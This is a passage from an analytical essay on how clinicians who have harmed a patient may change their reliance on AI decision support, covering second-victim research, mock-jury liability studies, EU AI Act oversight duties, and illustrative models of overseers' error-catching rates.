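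The usual reply is that people can care for clinicians without forgetting the patient. Wu put patients first in the original editorial and said doctors have an ethical duty to tell them about errors. A BMJ blog post describes helping injured colleagues as an ethical obligation, but also calls for clinicians to remember the people they have harmed and work to prevent similar harm.

That reply is better as a defense of the idea than as a description of current practice. Only 10% of the Tunisian doctors had told the patient about the error and asked for forgiveness, and only 11% of the Pakistani trainees had told the patient or family. Openness might even help doctors, since doctors in the North American survey were more likely to be distressed if they were dissatisfied with how they had disclosed a serious error. The critics are right that patients are often left out, but the evidence does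 not show that the term is the cause.

The Hospitalist's *When your medical error harmed a patient and you're wracked with guilt* says that medicine is moving away from the term "second victim". Other writers keep the term but prefer "second victim phenomenon" to "second victim syndrome", because distress after harming someone is not necessarily an illness.

The choice of name also affects what researchers study, because a definition based on trauma leads them to count symptoms and leave out clinicians who made a serious error but were not upset. Those clinicians matter just as much for understanding reliance on machines, since a person who feels nothing after a bad mistake may keep overruling good advice that a clinician who recovered well may have learned when to accept.

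### No questions about machines

No study appears to have asked clinicians whether they used decision support or AI differently after harming a patient. None of the 25 items in Scott and colleagues' interview guide mentions such a change. It is also absent from the changes that the Tunisian and Pakistani doctors could report and from the coping strategies in Bryan and colleagues' review. The omission is easier to understand in the older studies than in the Japanese survey, conducted in 2024, or the interviews with transplant surgeons, conducted in 2025.

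The closest evidence concerns written guidance rather than machine advice. In Pakistan, 77% of trainees said they used more evidence-based medicine after their error, which suggests they became more willing to follow impersonal rules. Among surgeons, only about 4% said they coped by reviewing research or guidelines. Neither figure measures whether clinicians followed guidance when it contradicted their own judgment.

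The survey answers suggest different reactions from the radiologist, depending on how she regards a flag. If she treats it like a senior colleague's opinion, she may look at it more often, as 85% of Bari and colleagues' trainees sought advice from seniors more often. If she treats it as another person's judgment, she may trust it less, as 53% did. If she treats it like a laboratory result, she may recheck it whenever she has doubts, as 74% did.

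Researchers could test this by surveying clinicians about the last time they disagreed with a machine before their error and the first time they did so afterwards. But clinicians would remember such small decisions poorly, so researchers would need to check the answers against the software's log.

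## Blame and legal liability when a machine gave advice

Some of the transplant surgeons interviewed about harm to their patients said they had thought about how a decision would look to colleagues. After missing a cancer, the radiologist has more reason than most to think about this. Fear of blame may push her towards the machine or away from it, depending on whom others blame when things go wrong.

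The table gives the likely consequences of following or overriding the tool's advice.

| What she did | The tool flagged the scan | The tool passed the scan as clear |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | She finds a cancer, and nobody blames her | She sends a healthy woman home, and nobody asks why |
| Followed wrong advice | She recalls a healthy woman, who may complain but is unlikely to sue | She and the tool both miss a cancer, and the patient may blame her, the hospital or the tool's maker |
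| Overrode right advice | She misses a cancer that the tool found, and the record shows the flag | She recalls a healthy woman, who is unlikely to sue |
| Overrode wrong advice | She spares a healthy woman more tests, and few people notice | She finds a cancer that the tool missed, and may get credit for it |

In both columns, a missed cancer is the outcome most likely to end in court. Fear of blame should therefore make her more likely to recall women, whatever the tool advises. But the tool's advice may change how harshly people judge a miss, and researchers have tested this with mock juries.

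### A missed bleed in the brain

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits against radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

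The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One group read nothing about AI. The others read that the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the abnormality or missed it, and some of them also learned how often the AI was wrong. These were the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
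| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The share of participants who sided against the radiologist was nearly 19 points higher when the radiologist overrode a correct AI than when there was no AI. It was about 6 points lower than with no AI when the AI also missed the bleed. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 260 people, so chance could explain the smaller difference but not the larger one. The figures are good evidence that a miss is harder to defend when the AI flagged the bleed, but weak evidence that it is easier to defend when the AI missed it too.

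Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as magic that gets everything right, which would explain why jurors became more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate. A radiologist whose lawyer can present that error rate has less reason to fear disagreeing with the tool.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and other researchers then tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed, that the radiologist had disagreed, and that the patient had suffered permanent brain damage. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, and others that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it. In the first group, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the second. The 95% confidence interval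 for the difference was about 11 to 33 points.

A second look therefore removed most or all of the extra blame, at least in this invented case. Recording the first look would also give researchers the unaided decision they need to measure reliance. It is still unknown whether a second look reduces blame when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

### Advice about a cancer drug

Older experiments looked at treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested a warning from legal scholars that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would expose themselves to lawsuits. In March 2020 they gave US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient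 came to harm in every version.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating meant less liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries consist of lay people. The table gives the average ratings.

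| The doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

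(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

In all four samples, people thought worst of doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose. But those doctors had gone against both the machine and normal practice. To separate the two, one can compare doctors who gave the same dose, with and without the AI's support. In 2020, support from the AI was worth

5.77 − 4.55 = 1.22 points for the standard dose, and 5.09 − 3.87 = 1.22 points for the unusual one.

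In the 2023 American sample, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points for either dose. The original pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, although the two studies also recruited participants through different companies and excluded different numbers of people.

German doctors rated the standard dose 0.24 points more favourably when the AI supported it, and the unusual dose 0.76 points more favourably. The sample had only 248 people, so the difference between the two effects may be chance. The doctors were also more lenient overall. Still, nothing in their answers suggests that a doctor would be safer ignoring the machine in a legal system that relies on experts.

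Tobia and colleagues point out that the patient always came to harm in their experiment, so doctors who accepted the advice had followed a wrong recommendation, and those who rejected it had ignored a right one. Participants may therefore have objected more to the rejection of good advice than to disagreement with a machine. The experiment did not include a case in which a doctor overrides bad advice and the patient does well, but such a case would rarely reach a court.

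Verdicts in real cases would be better evidence than ratings of invented ones, but there are too few verdicts. Michelle Mello and a co-author studied how courts might treat AI by analysing more than 800 cases, including cases about conventional software and events outside health care, according to Stanford University's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*.

### Fault that a machine cannot bear

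A court cannot hold software at fault, so a radiologist cannot legally share the blame for a missed cancer with a tool that missed it too. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where people put the blame when AI cannot bear it. They asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data, among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

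About a third of participants had assigned some of the fault to the AI. When they had to reassign it, they gave some to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company, in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to show how common the shift is, and none of the four stories concerned a doctor. Still, the radiologist has a reason to doubt that a joint error would be much easier on her than an error of her own.

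Radiologists disagree about who will be legally responsible for bad outcomes involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* describes a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In an American survey of breast-imaging specialists, more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### Blaming oneself for following advice

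Self-blame matters as well as blame from jurors. Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame* describes research by Kaitlin Woolley and Sunita Sah on how people judge themselves after taking bad advice. In five experiments, a total of about 3,200 people chose between two lotteries, one of which clearly had better prizes. An adviser who knew no more than the participants suggested the worse lottery to some of them. In four of the experiments, participants then won the lowest possible prize, 10 cents.

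People who had followed the suggestion felt more to blame for the result than people who had chosen without advice. They thought about how easily they could have ignored the suggestion, which made them feel the outcome had been under their control. But when people compared the options in advance, they expected following a suggestion to make them feel less to blame.

This is compatible with the mock juries being hardest on doctors who had rejected advice, because the studies compare different things. Bernstein found that people blame a doctor more for overriding a correct machine, and Woolley and Sah found that people blame themselves more for following a bad adviser against their own judgment. If both findings apply to the radiologist, other people will blame her more for dismissing a correct flag than if she had worked alone, and she may blame herself more if she suspects a tumour but accepts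 the tool's all-clear.

An expert tool might not have the same effect as an ignorant adviser. Someone who takes a plainly worse lottery can easily feel foolish, but a radiologist who defers to well-tested software has a better excuse. The effect did not appear when advice agreed with people's own judgment, so if a radiologist and the tool both found nothing suspicious, she probably would not blame herself more because the tool agreed with her.

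Self-blame may also have little effect on whether people use the same adviser again. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine losing money on plane tickets, a winter coat and shares, either after following wrong advice or after rejecting right advice. Average regret was about the same in both cases and did not depend on whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human expert. But willingness to use the adviser again averaged 3.75 out of 5 after rejecting right advice and 1.95 after following wrong advice.

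If regret was equal in both groups, it cannot explain a gap that large, although the questions about regret were not very reliable. The simplest explanation is that people prefer advisers who turn out to be right. The study also did not measure how willing people were before the loss, so it cannot show that rejecting good advice increased their willingness.

### Knowing when to trust the machine

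In 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that society now expects too much of doctors who use AI. One of them, Christopher Myers, calls this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). As Healthcare in Europe summarises the argument, people expect AI to reduce medical errors, but law and regulation have not kept up with its use. Doctors must therefore decide when to trust the AI and when to override it, and are held responsible if they choose wrongly. The researchers warn that this could lead to burnout and more errors.

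Evidence on how well people judge AI advice supports part of this argument. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people were weak at telling an AI's good advice from its bad advice, so a rule that punished every wrong choice would punish people for failing to do something they cannot reliably do. Shefali Patil, another of the researchers, adds in Medical Economics that even the creators of these systems cannot fully explain them.

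But the experiments do not suggest that jurors demand perfection. Half of Bernstein's participants sided with the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, and roughly a quarter did so even when the AI had found it. In the chemotherapy experiments, most average ratings were well above the midpoint, although a patient was harmed in every case. The legal standard is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, which leaves room for honest mistakes. The prediction about burnout and errors may be right, but the effect would be hard to separate from the other causes of burnout among doctors.

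Fear of being judged this way could also make doctors avoid asking the machine at all. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes models of doctors' behaviour by Tinglong Dai, an expert in business analytics, and his colleagues. In these models, doctors were less likely to use AI when they were unsure about a treatment. A doctor who never consults the software can't leave a record of having overruled it. The radiologist can't avoid the software's advice in this way if her tool marks every scan automatically.

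### When it is safer to accept a flag that is probably false

Unequal blame could change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose the tool flags a shadow, and after taking the flag into account she thinks there is a 1.5% chance of cancer, so the flag is almost certainly false.

Suppose a needless recall does 1 unit of harm to the patient and a missed cancer does 40. The expected harm is 0.015 × 40 = 0.60 if the radiologist dismisses the flag and 0.985 × 1 ≈ 0.99 if she accepts it. Dismissing it is therefore better for the patient.

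If a needless recall also harms the radiologist by 1 unit, and the harm to her from a miss is proportional to the share of jurors who sided with the patient in Bernstein's experiment, then a miss harms her by 75 units when the tool flagged the cancer. Her expected harm is 0.015 × 75 ≈ 1.13 if she dismisses the flag and still 0.99 if she accepts it. She is therefore safer accepting the flag, although the patient would be better off if she dismissed it.

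More generally, if a miss costs her B units, recalling the woman is safer for her whenever the chance of cancer is above

1 / (B + 1)

The table applies this to the three situations the mock jurors judged. The last column is for the case where she has recently missed a cancer and a second miss would cost her twice as much.

| The tool's advice | Cost to her of a miss | Safer to recall above | Safer to recall above, after an error |
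|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the shadow | 75 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| No tool | 56 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Passed the scan as clear | 50 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Recall is better for the patient only when the chance of cancer is above 2.4%. Before the error, if a shadow has a 1.5% chance of being cancer, the radiologist is safest following the tool's advice, whether it flags the scan or clears it. After the error, she is safest recalling the woman in both cases, so she would still follow a flag but start to overrule an all-clear.

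The differences between the rows are small because the tool's advice changes the cost of a miss much less than the general imbalance between missing a cancer and recalling a healthy woman does. If these invented costs are roughly right, fear of blame would affect how readily the radiologist recalls women much more than how much she defers to the machine. Real costs could differ greatly, since most missed cancers may never lead to a lawsuit and some radiologists care far more than others about being sued.

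### Doctors after a malpractice claim

No study described so far in this section observed people who had just made a serious error and then had to decide whether to follow a machine. The mock jurors judged fictional doctors. Woolley and Sah's participants had really lost a better prize, but they reported how they felt about it, not how they used the next advice they got. Studies of malpractice claims do record what real doctors do, but a claim usually arrives long after the error, and some accused doctors made no error.

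*How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) compared 295 emergency doctors in Florida who faced an allegation with 414 similar doctors who did not, over the two years before and after it. Afterwards, the accused doctors handled 9% fewer visits by patients who went home without being admitted, and the cost of treating each of these patients rose by 5%. They ordered more scans and laboratory tests. They were also more likely to leave the hospital where the alleged negligence had happened and work at a similar one.

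The doctors treated all kinds of patients more intensively, whereas doctors correcting a mistake should have changed most with patients like the one who complained. The changes were also about as large when the accusation was dropped as when it led to a payment. Both results suggest that the doctors were reacting more to the accusation than to anything it taught them about their skill. They fit defensive practice, although Carroll and colleagues could not check whether all the extra care was wasteful.

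Money is unlikely to be the main reason. Most doctors do not pay damages themselves even when they lose, and insurers have traditionally not raised a doctor's premium after a claim. An accused doctor loses time, reputation and peace of mind. Claims are also rarer than the fear of them might suggest, since fewer than 2% of patients harmed by negligence pursue one.

An earlier study by Carlson and colleagues, *Emergency Physician Practice Changes After Being Named in a Malpractice Claim* (2020), found much less change. It used records from 11 US states to compare 65 emergency doctors named in malpractice claims with 140 others in the same departments. After a claim, the accused doctors did not significantly change how many patients they admitted to hospital, how much care they gave per visit or how fast they worked. Carlson had thought it reasonable to expect more admissions, as doctors tried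 not to miss anything, according to Relias Media's *A Look at How ED Defendants Change Practice Habits After Litigation*. The accused doctors' patient satisfaction scores did rise, by 6.5 percentile ranks overall (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.4) and by 10.5 ranks among those accused of failing to diagnose something.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Carroll and colleagues had more than four times as many accused doctors and could see the care each patient received, while Carlson and colleagues used broader averages. A 5% rise in costs could easily be too small to detect with 65 doctors. Carlson and colleagues also measured how fast doctors worked, not how many patients they saw in total, so they could not have found the drop that Carroll and colleagues did. Carroll and colleagues cite research by Studdert and others that found an association between claims and the amount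 of work doctors do in wider US data, but this alone cannot show that the claims caused the change.

In Florida, a claim reached the doctor an average of about 15 months after the injury. Emergency doctors often don't know at the time that a patient has been harmed, so the claim may have been the first sign of a mistake for some of them. A radiologist may also learn of a missed cancer a year later, but possibly without being accused of anything. Comparing radiologists who hear of a miss from a colleague with those who hear of it from a lawyer would help separate the effect of the error from the effect of the blame.

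Both sets of records end by 2015, and neither covers AI use. An accused radiologist who cut her workload, as the Florida doctors did, might have more time to examine each of her tool's flags.

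## What oversight rules and tests assume about the human

The law often requires a person to oversee AI that influences serious decisions. One objection is that these rules assume the person will check the machine just as well in the week after making a terrible mistake as in any other week. The same objection applies to the tests that are supposed to show whether an overseer can do the job.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

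The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, education and hiring. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that provides such a system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
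- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Neither article mentions a change in the overseer's condition. The clause on automation bias comes closest, but it covers only over-reliance. It applies to a radiologist who accepts too many flags after missing a cancer, but not to one who decides to trust her own eye and then dismisses correct flags.

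Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found nothing in its legislative history to explain the choice. They list tiredness, workload and accountability among the causes of the bias. A hospital has far more control over these than the company that made the software, yet the Act gives the company the duty to enable awareness of the bias. They also warn that companies may do no more than issue a notice, and that measures against automation bias could make people discount good advice. If a radiologist missed a cancer by overruling the tool, a notice warning her not to rely on it too much encourages her to overrule it again.

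The Act's duties after a serious incident concern the system. The hospital must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the radiologist overruled a correct flag, the tool worked properly, so the hospital would probably have nothing to report. Neither article requires the hospital to ask whether she is ready to continue.

The hospital must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A missed cancer may take a year to be discovered, and a hospital that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the record of her decision by then.

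However, the Act does not prevent hospitals from dealing with the problem. "Necessary support" could easily include a second opinion or time off after an incident, and Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the risks and the context. I think the fairest reading is that the Act treats human judgment as fallible but does not address how it varies from week to week, leaving that to employers.

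More detailed standards may fill this gap. In August 2026, DIN, Germany's standards body, published a draft European standard on human oversight. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings on overload, on reviewing who does the oversight, and on testing for automation bias. No heading refers to an overseer's state after an incident, although a review of who does the oversight could consider it. DIN set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

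### When the duties start

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone Articles 14 and 26, but did not otherwise change them (the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page, 2026, reproduces the amendments). The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The later date will normally apply to the radiologist's tool because it is a medical device.

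Late standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Some hospitals may not have to comply even in 2028, because the rules will not cover a tool already in use unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit how far Article 14 applies to medical devices where existing device law protects patients equally well.

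The amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this, without guaranteeing that any person reaches a particular level. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. The change probably matters little after a serious error, because the error alters the radiologist's view of herself and leaves her understanding of the tool intact.

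### Guidance for doctors

Guidance on clinical AI also concentrates on whether a doctor checks the machine. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, uses a smart insulin pump as an example in its non-binding guide to Article 14. In the example, a device fault leads the AI to propose the wrong dose, no doctor checks it and the patient injects it. AESIA says people would then have handed medical control entirely to a fallible system. The example does not cover a doctor who checks the dose badly because she harmed another patient the day before.

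The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. Its general standards, *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024, also require doctors to seek and follow qualified advice if a health condition could affect their judgment or performance. This allows for changes in a doctor's fitness to work. But distress after an error is not necessarily a health condition, and the rule depends on doctors noticing the problem themselves.

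### Jobs in which an incident can end the shift

Some other industries treat a worker's state after an incident as a safety matter. Under EU Regulation 2015/340, air traffic controllers must not work if they doubt they can do so safely, and their employer can also declare them temporarily unable to work. The regulation's term for this is "provisional inability". EU Regulation 2017/373 requires employers to run a programme for managing controllers' stress after critical incidents.

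American rail rules are more specific. A 2014 Federal Railroad Administration rule requires the larger railways to offer employees directly involved in a critical incident counselling and relief from the rest of their shift, and to allow further time off where necessary and reasonable. Critical incidents include deaths and severe injuries, and catastrophic accidents likely to impair an employee's ability to work safely.

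These rules would need some changes to suit a hospital. A train driver who hits someone on the track knows it at once and has usually done nothing wrong. The radiologist made a decision that now looks wrong, and since she may not hear about it until later, any relief from duty would have to start when she does.

There is little evidence that debriefing or relief from duty makes later work safer, because most research on them measures distress. A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, found that a single debriefing session did not prevent the disorder. In one trial, people who had been debriefed were more likely to have it a year later. Relief from duty is hard to test, since few employers would choose at random which shaken drivers keep working. The Papworth study of surgeons who operated within 48 hours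 of a death is probably the closest to such a test in medicine, but it was too small to show whether operating so soon led to more deaths.

Compulsory relief could also lead some people to stop reporting their mistakes, if reporting them means losing shifts or damaging their reputation. The American rule avoids part of this problem by requiring an offer of relief and letting the employee decide whether to take it.

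### How researchers test people who work with AI

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways a regulator could check human oversight. An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for example, that the overseers have been told about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but it doesn't show whether the overseers catch the system's errors. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers count the bad outputs they detect and override. The test provides better evidence but costs far more.

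Langer and colleagues say it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, and mention system updates and personnel changes as possible occasions. I would add a serious error by an existing overseer, because a test she passed earlier is good evidence about her current work only if nothing important has happened to her since.

Most published experiments could not detect a change in people's reliance on machine advice after a recent serious error of their own. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments in which 616 people sorted pictures of invented tissue samples. Most of them had an AI's help with 60 samples and then sorted 25 alone. In the first experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they read that it was right 80% of the time. In the third, people warned about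 AI errors still made more mistakes with the AI's help than people who worked without it.

This is a sensible way to test a warning. But no participant had harmed a patient, each person sorted only 85 samples, and the main results compare group averages. An average can easily hide a few people who are doing badly. Suppose 100 professional overseers face 20 machine errors each and normally catch 80% of them. If two of the 100 have recently made a serious error of their own and catch only 55%, the average is

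(98 × 80% + 2 × 55%) / 100 = 79.5%

With 2,000 chances to catch an error, luck alone would typically move the average by about 0.9 points, so the half-point drop would be undetectable. The people most affected might also not volunteer.

To find a temporary dip, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and know when each learned of a serious error and which of the machine's outputs were wrong. Airports have a method that could help. Their X-ray software sometimes adds a fake weapon to the image of a bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was fake. A hospital could plant wrong AI outputs in the same way, as long as it corrected them before they affected a patient. If it already knew that the radiologist usually catches 80% of errors, then to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 55% it would need to plant about two dozen within the two weeks, which is a lot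 to add to the radiologist's work.

### Doctors who believed a faulty AI

An overseer can judge badly without having just made a serious error. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited doctors online for two experiments, 105 for the first and 118 for the second. Each doctor decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictional patients with a rare disease, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

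In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug that worked: doctors' rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
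| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: doctors' rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The wrong labels would have cost real patients their recovery. If the doctors in the first experiment had treated the "less sensitive" patients as often as the others, the number of extra recoveries among those 30 patients would have been about

30 × (0.893 − 0.557) × (0.70 − 0.20) ≈ 5

Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. This is only partly true of the first experiment. The doctors' average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for "less sensitive" patients but too high for the others. They also had some reason to believe the labels, because a well-tested AI would deserve more weight than 60 cases, and nobody told them whether this one had been properly tested.

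That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment. The average doctor left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and those patients recovered as often as the treated ones. The doctors could have seen that the drug was useless, whatever they thought of the AI.

The task was much simpler than medical practice. The doctors had no patient histories, and they saw the AI's label before making any decision, so nobody can calculate how often they changed their minds. But the results are a good reason not to treat an overseer's normal performance as a safe standard. A radiologist who has fully recovered from her error may still believe labels that her own patients' results contradict.

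Researchers could also use these experiments to study reactions to error. The data are public and include many cases in which a doctor went against the AI's label and then saw a bad result. Researchers could check how the same doctor treated the next patient with that label.

### What a temporary dip would cost

The size of the problem depends on how many overseers are affected at once. Suppose a hospital unit has 20 overseers, who together encounter 40 machine errors every two weeks. Each normally catches 80% of these errors, but only 55% for two weeks after a serious error of their own. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured such a drop.

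If each overseer makes one serious error a year, all at different times, the unit's average catch rate over the year is

80 − 25 × 2/52 ≈ 79.0%

If only one in ten of them makes such an error each year, the average is 79.9%, and a hospital could reasonably decide that other problems are more urgent.

A shared incident is different, for example when an inquiry finds that the whole unit overlooked a series of cancers. The table gives the number of machine errors the unit would miss in the following two weeks. The last column assumes that two overseers check each case independently and that the unit misses an error only if both miss it.

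| Overseers affected | Missed errors out of 40, one overseer per case | Missed errors out of 40, two overseers per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.6 |
| One of 20 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| All 20 | 18 | 8.1 |

With one overseer per case, a shared incident more than doubles the unit's missed errors for two weeks. Over a year, it adds about 10 missed errors, about the same as 20 separate incidents would. A yearly audit therefore could not show whether a unit had occasional individual lapses or a very dangerous two weeks.

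How often one incident affects a whole unit is uncertain. Patient Safety Solutions described obstetricians who became wary of some vaginal births after just hearing about a torn uterus. But Keating and colleagues found no change among other doctors in the same practice after a colonoscopy complication. Two weeks is also a guess, since the changes in doctors' choices described earlier lasted from less than three days to most of a year.

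The drop to 55% also assumes that making an error leads people to accept more advice, as the insulin patients did after their own mistakes. A radiologist who has become afraid of missing cancers may instead overrule more of the tool's all-clears and catch more of its errors. The table also doesn't count the additional good advice that a more compliant overseer would accept.

### Second readers, rotation and relief

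Defenders of current oversight can reply that well-run organisations already plan for periods when people perform poorly. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, though with exceptions for policing and border control. Hospitals also rotate staff between tasks and review past cases. These measures work even if nobody knows who is struggling or why. They also protect against tiredness and illness, which are surely more common than serious errors.

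The invented numbers support this reply. With two overseers per case, one shaken overseer raises the number of missed errors only from 1.6 to 1.8. Even if all 20 overseers are shaken, the unit misses about as many errors as a steady unit with one overseer per case.

But this protection works only if the second check is independent. If both readers see the same flag from the same tool, they may make the same mistake. Some hospitals also want AI to replace the second reader, and on a night shift there may never have been one. The AI Act does not require a second person for medical AI. Rotation helps a shaken radiologist only if she happens to be due to rotate.

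Relief from duty also adds to colleagues' work. If the unit sends one shaken overseer home for two weeks, her 19 colleagues each take on about 5% more cases. The unit would then miss 8 errors instead of 8.5, but this small gain disappears if the extra work lowers her colleagues' catch rate from 80% to 78.75%. Alternatively, she could keep working while colleagues recheck all her cases. That would take them about as much time as doing her cases themselves, and the unit would miss about 7.8 errors.

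In either case, the hospital would have to act as soon as she learns of her error, as the railways do after an accident, without waiting for her work to get worse. She meets only about two machine errors in a fortnight, so even if her catch rate has fallen to 55%, there is about a 30% chance that she will catch both.
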